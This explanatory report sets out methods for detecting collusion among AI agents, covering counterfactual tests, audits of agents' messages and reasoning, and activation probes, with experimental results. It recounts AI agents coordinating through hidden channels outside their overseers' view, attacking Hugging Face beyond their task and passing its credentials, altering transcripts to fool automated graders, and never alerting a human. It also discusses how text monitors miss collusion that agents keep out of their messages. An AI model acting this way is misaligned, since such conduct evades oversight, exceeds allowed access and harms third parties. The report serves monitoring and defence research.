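Anthropic's pricing game shows that closing one channel may not stop agents from coordinating. With a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched prices through the public listings board when the researchers removed every direct channel.

The agents could still have colluded tacitly through the board, but an operator who expected the collusion to depend on messages would have taken this result as proof of innocence. Anthropic's account does not give the prices in each version, so it is unclear how much the private channel added.

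The test can also run in the other direction, by giving agents a channel they did not have before. Nakamura and colleagues did this in Colosseum, where agents work together on tasks such as sharing out software jobs. Each combination of choices has a known score, so the researchers can calculate how far the group falls short of the best cooperative outcome:

regret = *F*(*x**) − *F*(*x*)

Here *x* is the combination the agents chose, *x** is the best possible combination and *F* is the group's score. If the best allocation of jobs scores 100 and the agents' allocation scores 85, the regret is 15. This differs from the regret audit of a single seller, which measures only what that seller could have gained.

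A high regret may just mean that the agents performed badly, so Nakamura and colleagues also calculated how much more reward each agent could have gained by changing only its own choice. They averaged this missed reward over the suspected pair and over the other agents. The pair's advantage is the others' average minus its own. If the two suspects could each have gained 1 point and the others could have gained 4 points on average, the pair has an advantage of 3.

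The researchers ran 19 models on the same ten problems with and without a private channel between two randomly chosen agents. They neither told the agents to collude nor hinted that they should. Another language model scored the conversations for signs of collusion from 0 to 5, and the average score was 0.51 higher with the private channel (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval of −0.52 to 1.19 includes zero, so the researchers detected no change in what the agents gained.

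The pair's advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, but about half would show an increase even if the channel had no effect. This weakens the headline finding that most models tend to collude without a prompt. A longer test of GPT-4.1-mini did find a significant gain, but Nakamura and colleagues chose that model because its gain had already looked large, and they describe the result as exploratory.

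The private channel also gave the two agents more room to communicate, so the experiment could not separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the extra room. An operator could add a control that gives the two agents an extra channel of the same size but lets everyone read it. If the agents behave the same way with either channel, secrecy probably isn't the reason for their behavior.

Closing a channel has a similar problem, because it also removes honest information. In a small pilot, Cahyono cut off all messages between GPT-6-Luna agents that had been colluding, and they accepted 4 of 60 pieces of work. An honest agent should also reject work when it has no evidence of what its partner did, so the drop does not show that the agents had used the messages to reach an agreement.

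Repairing the channel was more informative. Cahyono told colluding agents that complete logs would now fit, and planted faults in their partners' work. GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek agents each accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases, and Gemini agents in 2 of 45. In a separate pilot, none of the GPT-6-Luna agents lied to an auditor to protect a partner. The agents seem to have got used to ignoring a rule they could not satisfy, and they showed little sign of loyalty to one another. An operator who finds this pattern should fix the rule before replacing the agents.

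### Tracing one agent's effect on another

A message can predict what its sender will do without affecting anyone else. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play simple games with a communication channel. In one case, the messages carried information about the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent or the game. A statistic linking messages to the sender's actions would have wrongly suggested that the agents were communicating.

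An operator has to observe the agent that receives a message to check whether the message matters. Suppose one salt supplier's agent announces that it will bid above £150 a tonne, and a second agent then bids above that price. The operator can replay the second agent's decision with the announcement replaced by a harmless message of similar length. If the second agent's bids stay the same, this announcement probably did not influence them, although earlier ones may have.

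Influence alone does not show who benefits. Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, approached this through poker, where the rules forbid players to collude. Their method builds a collusion table, which records how far each player's choices help or hurt each of the others. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Effect on A's winnings | Effect on B's winnings | Effect on C's winnings |
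|---|---|---|---|
| A's choices | – | +6 | −4 |
| B's choices | +5 | – | −3 |
| C's choices | −1 | 0 | – |

A and B help each other and hurt C, as a colluding pair would. A player who is merely bad at poker would tend to help everyone. The investigator does not need to know in advance how the colluders operate, so the method may catch new schemes. By contrast, *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) uses the mutual information between players' actions. This detected varying levels of collusion in repeated games such as rock paper scissors, but mutual information does not show which player gains.

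In markets, though, who benefits can be a misleading sign of collusion. When Gemini and DeepSeek sellers competed in Lee's experiment, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. The slightly lower price won DeepSeek more customers, and DeepSeek earned significantly more than Gemini, although Gemini had pushed the price up. A collusion table would probably show Gemini helping DeepSeek, even though the sellers had no way to agree on anything.

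### Removing the incentive or the memory

Cahyono's results show that testing for emergent collusion by no longer rewarding it can fail badly once the collusion has formed. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work after each change.

| Change to the saved pair | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
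| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops with notice | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Penalty for unverified acceptance | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Reward stops, private reflections deleted | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| Reward stops, reasons for past verdicts deleted | 26 | 99 | 100 |
| Reward stops, all memory wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

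Agents that had never received a reward did not collude in any of 150 episodes per model. The reward was therefore necessary to start the collusion, though not to keep it going. An operator who stopped the reward and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the reward had never caused the collusion. The operator should compare fresh agents with and without the reward to find out what started the behaviour. Saved pairs are better for finding out what will stop it.

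When Cahyono wiped the agents' entire memory, the collusion ended in every history. Deleting only part of the memory usually did not end it, and the part that mattered depended on the model. GPT-6-Luna's collusion relied on the past chat, while DeepSeek kept colluding almost unchanged whichever part was deleted. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that remembered only their last five episodes stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

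However, a memory wipe erases everything the agents have learned about the task and each other, including honest habits as well as collusive ones. If a reviewer becomes stricter after a wipe, it may have lost a secret understanding with its partner or just forgotten that the partner is reliable. Deleting one kind of record at a time takes longer but gives the operator a better idea of what sustains the behaviour.

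### When a test misleads

Fresh agents are not always a reliable baseline for a counterfactual test. In the work-checking environment, they follow the rule and reject. But in Cahyono's simulated market with two GPT-6-Luna sellers, fresh agents opened near the highest price allowed, above the monopoly level. Replacing a colluding seller disrupted the old price, but the new prices were even further from the competitive level.

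In a simulated auction with ten traders, Cahyono wiped the sellers' memories, but they read the public record of past trades and asked the same price as before. No seller in that market could gain by undercutting the others, so the unchanged price was not evidence of collusion. It also didn't show that memory was unimportant, because the public record had replaced it.

If the behaviour doesn't change, the operator may have changed the wrong thing. In the experiments above, stopping the reward, closing the private channel and deleting private reflections all left most or some of the behaviour in place. Before running a test, it helps to write down which explanation the test could rule out. For example, if the behaviour continues after the operator closes a message channel, that can count against an agreement that depends on new messages, but it does little to rule out coordination between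 agents that watch each other's prices.

Results from replays may also not carry over to deployment. Cahyono's agents kept complete transcripts, but deployed agents may work from summaries or look up past records. Results can also depend on the task. After a notice that the reward had stopped, GPT-6-Luna pairs still colluded in 56 per cent of episodes when they checked code, but in only 1 of 25 when they searched databases. Cahyono also selected pairs that had begun colluding fairly quickly, which may make collusion look more persistent than it usually is.

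The model may change between runs, especially if a provider hosts it. Lee collected the data on two consecutive days with identical settings. Markets with two Gemini and two GPT sellers captured 5 per cent of the possible collusive gain on the first day and 65 per cent on the second. The difference could be chance, since this was one of 11 comparisons, but Lee could not rule out a change by a provider. An operator can protect against this problem by running the changed and unchanged versions over the same period, in random order.

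Agents may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Nakamura and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by using realistic, interactive tasks, but they did not measure whether their agents recognised the tests and behaved better. As a partial check, the operator can resume some saved sessions without changing anything. If the suspicious behaviour disappears even in these sessions, the replay itself is affecting the agents, and any differences between the sessions that were changed become hard to interpret.

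Testing agents in live use avoids some of these problems but can hurt the people the operator is trying to protect. Forcing a salt supplier to bid low costs the supplier money, and a replacement agent that opens near the maximum price could make the town pay more. Faulty code that a reviewer accepts might reach customers. Tests that could cause such harm belong in a copy of the system, even if the copy is imperfect.

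None of these language-model experiments used a counterfactual test to flag colluding groups among honest ones, so they provide no recall or false-positive rate. An operator would have to measure those by running the same test on agents known to be honest, including agents that have good reasons to trust their partners.

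## What can be learned from agents' messages and stated reasoning?

Changing the conditions can show that one agent's behaviour depends on another's. An operator may learn why by reading what the agents wrote, in a communication audit.

Agents send public messages to the whole group, such as a committee debating before a vote, and private messages only to chosen partners. An agent's chain of thought is usually not addressed to anyone. Colluding agents have the most reason to be careful in public messages, which are often the only messages outsiders can read.

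### Finding the channels

An audit starts with a list of the channels that agents are allowed to use. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, which lets an agent start a few subagents and exchange information with them. An operator can record everything that passes through such a tool.

The operator should then check every other place where one agent can leave something that another can read, including any shared service that agents can write to, whatever its official purpose. When OpenAI reviewed its training runs, it found that agents often began by writing notes to shared infrastructure as a memory aid or to test a system. Other agents found the notes, sometimes inferred that they were not the only agents there, and started using the same service to collaborate.

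Agents may exchange messages in several places. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in the July incident had set up another message board about five hours before the main one, and that some passed files through outside services. When OpenAI responded on 20 July, it disabled 311 storage areas on its package server that agents had used for messages.

Agents can also pass information through other agents, and Rose and colleagues count two agents as connected even if this is their only link. An audit that covers only direct messages between two suspected agents would miss messages relayed by a third.

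### Linking messages to agents and actions

Operators can then try to work out who wrote each message. The names agents use are weak evidence, because anyone on an open board can post under any name. In July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and triggered an unwanted response. Wijk and colleagues instead searched the agents' transcripts, which record what each agent reasoned, did and received. Of 100 randomly chosen messages, they traced 93 to the exact action in which an agent wrote them, and found a likely author for another six.

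Tracing a sample of messages to their authors also shows whether the records are complete. At first, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They sampled 15 messages about the attack and found the author of only three in that set. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI later supplied a much larger set, selected by a simple search for the message board, and it included almost every author. Without this check, the researchers might have based their account on a minority of the participants.

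The operator then compares the messages with what the agents did next, because Nakamura and colleagues found that agents sometimes plan to collude and then don't. Suppose one salt supplier's agent sometimes writes to another supplier's agent before a tender. The second agent bids above £150 a tonne in 34 of the 40 tenders that follow a message (85 per cent), but in only 18 of the other 60 (30 per cent). That difference is a good reason to read the messages. But the first agent might write more often when salt is scarce and bids would be high anyway. Replaying some of the second agent's decisions without the message would help to show whether the messages raise its bids.

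### Judging what the messages mean

A person or a language model then interprets the messages. Wijk and colleagues used a model for most of this work. It searched all the transcripts 12 times, each time for a different kind of behaviour. It explained what was happening in each relevant entry and rated the entry's importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents studied the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and the researchers checked selected passages.

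The results depended heavily on what the researchers searched for. An early search for deception missed agents that had altered their own transcripts, but a later search for tampering found them. A strict search suggested that at least 20 per cent of the agents were interested in such tampering, while some looser searches suggested around 50 per cent.

It also helps to search for more than orders and plans. Fewer than 4,000 of the messages on the board were mainly about coordinating work, while more than 37,000 shared information or ideas and more than 19,000 asked a question or made a request. Many of these would look harmless to a reader who did not know the agents were supposed to work alone.

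The AI agents doing the analysis made some serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face, but did not make clear that the agent had disguised it as a routine test. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often accepted an agent's view of its own conduct uncritically in its summaries. The researchers also could not rule out that the model had lied, since it was one of the two models involved in the attack.

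An operator can reduce these risks by using a model from a different developer and having people check a random sample of its verdicts. The sample should include text the model marked harmless, because otherwise nobody will discover what it misses. Thorough reading is also expensive. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits on roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each, though a routine monitor that read each transcript once would cost much less.

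### When agents say what they are doing

Reading agents' messages and reasoning works well when the agents are open about their plans, as they often were in July. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents recognised in their chain of thought that attacking Hugging Face was not part of their task. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

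A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. An operator who relied on agents to report one another would have heard nothing, although the evidence was in the agents' reasoning.

OpenAI also describes its models as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the automated graders. It says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. According to OpenAI's timeline, the first message on the new board dates from the afternoon of 8 July, and agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July. The page would therefore have come at most about a day and a half after the first message.

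OpenAI, the operator, made this claim when it already knew what the agents had done. It gives no false-positive rate, so it is unclear how many other alerts the monitor would have sent while tens of thousands of agents were running. Staff who receive too many false alarms may ignore a real one. And on 27 June, responders had discovered agents using a message board and still let the evaluation continue.

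The claim is still plausible, because Wijk and colleagues independently found that the agents' reasoning was explicit. The main problem in July may have been that nobody was reading it. OpenAI had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on its staff's coding agents and paid less attention to research runs. It has since extended the monitoring to training and evaluations of its most capable models.

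OpenAI also reviewed the reasoning from one of the training runs behind the model that led the July attack. The rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the run, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. An operator who only counted unauthorised messages would have missed this increase. A monitor should therefore also grade how serious each message is, and the operator should track the serious ones separately.

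Future agents may reveal less in their reasoning. Rose and colleagues cite research that found chain-of-thought monitoring fragile under training pressure. If developers penalise suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to omit it while continuing the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought. They suggest this may be why agents tried to alter the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to alter their reasoning.

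### When agents do not say it

Operators who read agents' messages and stated reasoning cannot find an agreement that the agents never wrote down. In the work-checking environment, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of the 229 rounds that Rose and colleagues counted as collusive.

Mohsin and Rahman had more success with episodes released by Shi and colleagues, whose agents also review each other's work. A simple classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.89, which they attribute to the agents discussing their collusion openly. This seems to contradict the 2 in 229, but the episodes may have come from different models or tasks. A word-count classifier can also work without an explicit agreement if some words, such as expressions of approval, are more common in collusive episodes.

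Rose and colleagues also tested a harder case, a blackjack game in which colluding agents pass information through public signals. Language models judging the transcripts, including strong Claude models, could not tell collusive games from honest ones without examples. After seeing a few examples from the data used to train the activation probes, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 collusive games. With so few games, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 74 per cent.

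Mohsin and Rahman ran the most detailed test of text monitors. Committees of three to eight agents discussed a decision in public for four rounds before voting. In 1,000 of these discussions, one or more agents had secret instructions to steer the vote towards the worse option. In 57 per cent of those 1,000 discussions, none of the secretly instructed agents argued for that option in public before the vote.

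Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each message supported, to find out how much a reader could learn from the agents' public positions. On a sample of 60 messages, its labels matched the majority view of three people 97 per cent of the time. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. The table compares this classifier with monitors that read the messages. Each was allowed to raise false alarms in at most 1 per cent of honest groups.

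| Monitor | What it read | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier of public positions | Which option each public message supported | 5% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-14B as judge | Public messages | 10% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned language model | Public messages | 18% | 0.72 |
| Word-count classifier | Public messages | 20% | 0.68 |
| Mistral-Small-24B as judge | Public messages | 25% | 0.67 |
| Word-count classifier | Instructions and private messages | 49% | Not reported |

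The classifier of public positions had 5 per cent recall, which is best understood as the limit for a monitor that knows only which option each agent supported. Mohsin and Rahman describe the classifier as an upper bound on what any reader could learn from the public record, but four monitors that read the messages had higher recall. Messages contain other clues, such as tone and hedging. The limit also varies with the task, and the same method caught 36 per cent of attempts when agents reviewed code.

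The ceiling is also less worrying for collusion that succeeds. Only about 78 of the 412 successful attempts (19 per cent) included no public argument for the worse option. Most of the silent attempts failed, probably because it is hard to win a committee vote without arguing for anything. But silence may not be a disadvantage in other settings, such as bidding, where a salt supplier's agent can keep its bid high without persuading anyone.

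Timing also made a large difference. The two language-model judges each had an AUROC of 0.97 when they could see how the agents had voted, but only 0.67 before the vote. A text audit may therefore be much better at explaining harm afterwards than at preventing it.

Giving the word-count classifier the private messages and instructions raised its recall from 20 to 49 per cent. But that text included the secret instruction to collude, which would not exist for collusion that emerged without instruction. The agents also ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so the results show the limits of reading messages but not of reading a chain of thought.

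Agents can also, in principle, hide messages in ordinary-looking text so well that nobody could detect them from the text alone.

### Are the transcripts accurate?

An audit also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence that agents had altered entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These entries misrepresent what happened, for example by showing a false result for a command. But in its report published the same day, OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see.

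These statements can both be true if OpenAI uses "affected" to mean only that the stored logs were edited, or if its monitors use different logs from the ones the researchers received. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had interfered with what the system reported at the time, and the transcript then preserved the false report. They found no case in which an agent had successfully changed an earlier entry in the stored transcript.

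The statements conflict if the monitors read the same transcripts and OpenAI means that every entry was accurate. It seems more likely that OpenAI means only that nobody edited the logs. That assurance is weaker than it sounds, because an unedited log can still contain false entries.

The alterations did little damage in this case. The ones the researchers found were all small, obvious tests, and the steps that set them up remained visible in the transcripts. The agents were trying to fool an automated grader that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts, and they rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people.

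But 96 is a minimum, because the search missed at least one agent that the researchers knew had altered its transcript, and more skilful tampering would be harder to find. The messages on the board may also have been altered. OpenAI copied them on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights that probably let them edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the board significantly, but they did not examine the period after agents gained those rights.

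An operator can guard against false entries by comparing transcripts with records the agents cannot access, such as a separate log of network connections. If a transcript shows a harmless test but the network log shows a connection to another company, the operator should investigate.

### False alarms

Permitted teamwork can look like collusion. An agent that asks another for an answer may be doing its job if it uses the official collaboration tool, but breaking the rules if it leaves the same question on a package server. A monitor therefore needs information on which agents may communicate, through which channels and about what. This was simple in July because the agents were supposed to be isolated, so any contact was a warning sign. It would be harder on the procurement platform, where two suppliers in an open joint venture may discuss their bids with each other but must not involve the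 other two suppliers.

Recall in the table is low partly because Mohsin and Rahman included honest groups that they designed to resemble colluders. Some of these groups argued openly for the worse option, so a monitor that flagged every such argument would have raised too many false alarms.

Agents may also mention collusion without taking part in it. In that experiment, the agents that refused to collude did so in private messages, so a monitor that searched those messages for talk of a scheme could flag these agents by mistake. Wijk and colleagues found an agent that called the activity on the board malicious and decided to avoid it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, an attempt to manipulate a person into giving access.

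Searches for rare behaviour are especially likely to produce false alarms. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned only 10 results, and between four and seven of them were wrong. To reduce these errors, an operator can ask the model to identify who proposed the plan, who accepted it and what they did next. If nobody accepted, the message may still be worth reading, but it is not evidence that the agents colluded.

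### The privacy cost

An operator who reads all of the agents' messages and reasoning will see a lot of text that has nothing to do with collusion. The July agents were working on test problems, but a deployed agent's transcript may include a customer's emails, medical details or complaints about an employer. The customer may not know that the agent has copied their words into its reasoning, or that someone else might read it.

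The archive of agents' messages is a security risk. According to OpenAI, agents had posted working credentials for Hugging Face's systems on the message board, so anyone who copied the board for an audit also copied those credentials. An operator should remove or replace secrets before sharing such records, and limit who can open the originals.

On a platform that hosts competitors, a full audit could make collusion easier. If the procurement platform collected the reasoning of all four salt suppliers' agents, it would know each firm's costs and planned bids. A leak would give the suppliers the information they need to form a cartel. It would be safer for each supplier to keep its own agent's reasoning and release the relevant parts when a screen or other evidence gives the platform a reason to ask.

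If a model reads the transcripts first, fewer people see private text, but humans still have to check the alarms and read a random sample of unflagged transcripts to find out what the model missed. Most of the people whose data is in that sample will have had nothing to do with any collusion, so the sample should be only as large as the operator needs to estimate the model's errors.

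## What do probes of a model's internal activity detect?

An agent can keep a plan out of its messages and stated reasoning, but the model still has to process its instructions and the conversation before it writes anything. An operator with access to the model can record that processing as numbers and search them for signs of collusion.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Qwen3-32B, one of the models in the studies below, has 64 layers and 5,120 activations per token at each layer. An activation probe combines activations into a single score.

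### From activations to a score

Rose and colleagues and Mohsin and Rahman build their probes in much the same way:

1. They run groups of agents in which they know who is colluding, and record each agent's activations at the last token of its public messages. They use a few layers near the middle of the model.
2. They rescale each activation so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training data.
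3. They fit a logistic regression, a standard method that gives every activation a weight. The weighted sum should be high for colluders and low for honest agents.
4. They calculate the same weighted sum for agents that were not in the training data.

If *zⱼ* is an agent's *j*-th activation and *wⱼ* its weight, the score is:

*s* = Σ *wⱼ* *zⱼ*

If a probe had weights of 0.6 and 0.8, an agent with activations of 2 and 1 would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Standardising the scores against those of honest agents also helps, because a score of 3 then means three standard deviations above the average for honest agents.

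A probe learns any difference between its two sets of training messages, even if that difference isn't collusion. Mohsin and Rahman trained a classifier on message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size, with no access to the model. It separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.88, so a probe could easily learn such differences instead of collusion.

### Combining the scores of a group

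Suppose four agents have standardised scores of 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and −0.3. The operator wants to know whether any of them are colluding but does not know which ones to suspect.

A generalised likelihood-ratio test compares the collusive explanation that fits the scores best with the explanation that everyone is honest:

Λ = max over *G* and *θ* of *p_G*(*s* | *θ*) / *p*₀(*s*)

Here *p*₀(*s*) is the probability density of the scores if nobody colludes, and *p_G*(*s* | *θ*) is their density if subgroup *G* colludes, where *θ* describes how collusion changes *G*'s scores. A large Λ is evidence of collusion.

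The formula is simpler if honest scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and if collusion raises every colluder's score by the same unknown amount *δ*. For a subgroup of *k* agents with a total score of *S*, the logarithm of the ratio is *δS* − *kδ*²/2. Its maximum is *S*²/(2*k*), reached when *δ* equals the subgroup's average score, *S*/*k*. The operator can therefore rank subgroups with positive total scores by *S*/√*k*.

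| Suspects | Calculation | Statistic | Threshold for a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring agent | 2.1/√1 | 2.10 | 2.23 |
| Best pair | 4.0/√2 | 2.83 | 2.30 |
| All four agents | 3.9/√4 | 1.95 | 1.64 |

The best group of three gives 4.2/√3 = 2.42, so the pair with scores of 2.1 and 1.9 is the best explanation overall.

Each statistic needs its own threshold because some are more likely than others to be high by chance. The whole-group figure is a single value, but the highest score is the largest of four and the best pair is the best of six. With a threshold of 2 for all of them, the highest score would flag about 9 per cent of honest groups and the whole-group figure about 2 per cent. In the example, the highest single score is larger than the whole-group figure, but only the whole-group figure is above its own threshold. An operator who searches subgroups of every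 size needs yet another threshold.

These thresholds hold only under the simple assumptions above. Agents that read the same conversation will often have correlated scores, so an operator should set real thresholds using records of honest groups.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a likelihood-ratio test would have the highest possible recall for any given false-positive rate if the operator knew exactly which agents might collude and how much this would raise their scores. The lemma doesn't apply when the subgroup is unknown, because the best statistic depends on which agents are colluding. For example, if four agents score 3.5, 0, 0 and 0, the highest score is a clearer sign of collusion than the whole-group figure, which is only 1.75. If all four score 1.5, the whole-group figure is the clearer sign, at 3. The operator could average the likelihood ratio over all subgroups instead of taking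 the maximum, but nobody has shown that either method is always better.

Operators can also choose whether to compare the suspects with a fixed baseline or with the rest of the group. Rose and colleagues use the rest of the group. Their statistic, Deception Split, subtracts the average of the two lower scores from the average of the two higher ones. In the example, this gives 2.0 − (−0.05) = 2.05. The comparison is useful if a new task raises every agent's score by the same amount, but it would miss a group in which all four agents collude equally. Mohsin and Rahman found that it worked best with exactly two colluders and performed much worse with larger coalitions. With their own probe, using the highest single score worked for coalitions of two to seven.

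An operator who repeats a test after every round will eventually get a false alarm by chance. HELIOS, a detection framework by Rose and colleagues, includes a way to limit this risk. The operator starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it each round by a measure of the new evidence. The measure must average no more than 1 when everyone is honest. In that case, the chance that the running value ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent, no matter how long the agents run. The guarantee can fail if the measure is the maximum over subgroups, and the method has not yet been tested at large scale.

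### Near-perfect results on NARCBench

Rose and colleagues trained their probes on the committee votes in NARCBench, which cover 50 scenarios in 17 fields such as medicine, finance and law. Of the collusive runs, they kept only the 36 in which both colluders had coordinated and voted as instructed. They then tested the probes, without retraining, on two sets of tasks that work differently from the votes. One set covers six kinds of work, including code review, stock analysis and news reporting. The other is a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and signals the count to a partner through ordinary table talk, using a code the two agents invent before each game.

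The table shows the range of AUROCs across five ways of combining the agents' activations or scores. All four models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

| Model | Committee votes | Six other kinds of work | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
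| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The best method for each model reached 0.99 or 1.00 on the blackjack game. Language models that read the same table talk mostly did much worse, but Claude Sonnet 5 made no errors once it had a description and examples of this kind of signalling. The best method varied by model. With GPT-OSS-20B, it was the average similarity between the agents' activations, which does not use the probe's scores. With the DeepSeek model, that method came last, at 0.76. An operator with no labelled examples of collusion in a new setting would not know which method to trust.

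Results on the six other kinds of work were also uneven. With Qwen3-32B, the highest single score separated collusive from honest code reviews perfectly, but its AUROC on a software deployment task was 0.32, meaning that honest groups usually looked more suspicious than collusive ones. Each kind of work had at most six collusive runs, so these figures are imprecise. When Mohsin and Rahman pooled the released data for all six, the best method for each model had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85 and caught only 17 to 23 per cent of collusive cases at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

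Collusion was harder to detect in larger groups. Rose and colleagues ran eight Qwen3-32B agents instead of four, with two to four colluders. The best AUROC on the six other kinds of work fell from 0.88 to between 0.64 and 0.74, while the blackjack results stayed close to 1.00.

The probes separated collusive from honest blackjack games almost perfectly even though the signalling often worked badly, so the results do not mean that the probes detected successful signalling. If the scheme works, the partner should bet more when the count is high. The correlation between the partner's bets and the count averaged 0.42, but it was above 0.5 in only 11 of the 20 games and was −0.88 in one. Rose and colleagues checked the weaker games and kept them because the agents were still trying to collude.

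One possible reason is that the colluders' secret instructions were still in the model's input when the researchers recorded its activations. To guard against such shortcuts, Rose and colleagues varied the agents' names and the wording of the instructions, gave some honest agents forceful personalities, and asked every agent the same final question. They also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. But these checks could not show whether the probe detected collusion or the secret instructions, because only the colluders had such instructions.

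### Weaker results on emergent collusion

Emergent collusion is a useful test of probes because the agents have not been told to collude, so there is no such instruction for the probes to detect. Rose and colleagues applied their probes to the work-checking environment, in which agents come to accept work they cannot verify. Three of the five methods had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than chance. A method that measured the similarity between agents' activations had an AUROC of 0.64, and a classifier that used all the agents' activations together had one of 0.73.

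They also built a simplified version of the July message board, where GPT-OSS-120B agents could find a request for help and post a solution. In 1,152 runs with four agents each, only four agents posted one. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but these are weak evidence with so few positive cases. The probes also came from a different model with almost twice as many activations per token, so the researchers had to discard some of the probes' numbers to make them fit GPT-OSS-120B. They describe the results as exploratory.

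Mohsin and Rahman had no success on the emergent episodes that Shi and colleagues released. Without retraining, their probe had an AUROC of 0.50.

### Agents that refuse to collude

NARCBench combines receiving an instruction to collude with deciding to follow it. Mohsin and Rahman designed their benchmark to separate the two. In 300 of their committee discussions, the selected agents received the same secret instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a note saying they had decided not to take part. These refusers followed the note in 681 of their 706 private replies.

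The researchers first trained a probe using the published method, on colluders and honest agents from the same discussions. Its AUROC for telling colluders from refusers was 0.46, which is no better than chance. An operator who acted on its alarms would have punished agents for being told to collude, even though they had refused. The probe was also poor at telling colluders from honest agents that had a legitimate reason to confer in private, with an AUROC of 0.60.

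They then trained a second probe, adding refusers and other innocent cases that resemble collusion to the honest examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it caught 86 per cent of collusion attempts before the vote.

But the refusers' prompts still differed from the colluders' prompts, because only the refusers' prompts contained the note. The researchers therefore removed the secret instruction, the note and the private messages from the model's input and recorded its activations for the same public messages again. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61, so the probe had been relying mostly on the removed text.

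The drop was smaller in the three replications. The AUROC without the instruction was 0.75 when the agents reviewed code, 0.77 with Qwen3-32B and 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B. Mohsin and Rahman had decided in advance to count a result of 0.75 or less as a full replication, and only the code-review result met that standard. Removing the instruction also gives the probe a kind of input that was not in its training data, which could lower its score for reasons unrelated to collusion. The instruction still seems to explain most of the probe's success, though probably not all.

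Another comparison used unaltered inputs. Some agents instructed to collude neither made a private deal nor voted for the worse option. The probe flagged 59 per cent of the discussions in which the colluders did not act on the instruction, compared with 90 per cent of those in which they did.

Mohsin and Rahman also measured how much better a monitor can score when it is tested after the vote. They defined successful collusion by how the colluders voted. A rule that flagged any group with a vote for the worse option detected successful collusion with an AUROC of 0.990 without using the model's activations, but it could detect nothing before the vote.

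It is unclear how much this affects NARCBench. Mohsin and Rahman write that NARCBench scores its committees after the vote. In the latest version of their paper, Rose and colleagues write in one appendix that they recorded the committees' activations during three rounds of discussion, but in another that they recorded them at the final vote.

That version does not discuss the tests with refusers, but it acknowledges that a probe might classify agents by features of their prompts. It argues that good results on unfamiliar tasks are evidence against this. Such results are some evidence that the probe does not rely on particular names or phrases. They are weaker evidence that it does not just detect the presence of a secret instruction, because the colluders in the blackjack game and the six other kinds of work also had one.

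### Agents that choose for themselves

Mohsin and Rahman tested whether activations contain any sign of an agent's decision whether to collude. They gave agents the collusive instruction and told them they could choose whether to follow it. 1,802 joined and 560 refused. Because every agent received the instruction, a probe cannot separate the two groups just by detecting it. The main version used only the 674 agents that had both agreed in private and voted for the worse option.

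| Test | Published method | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers (AUROC) | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed (AUROC) | Not reported | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join against those that chose not to (AUROC) | Not reported | 0.86 | 0.98 |
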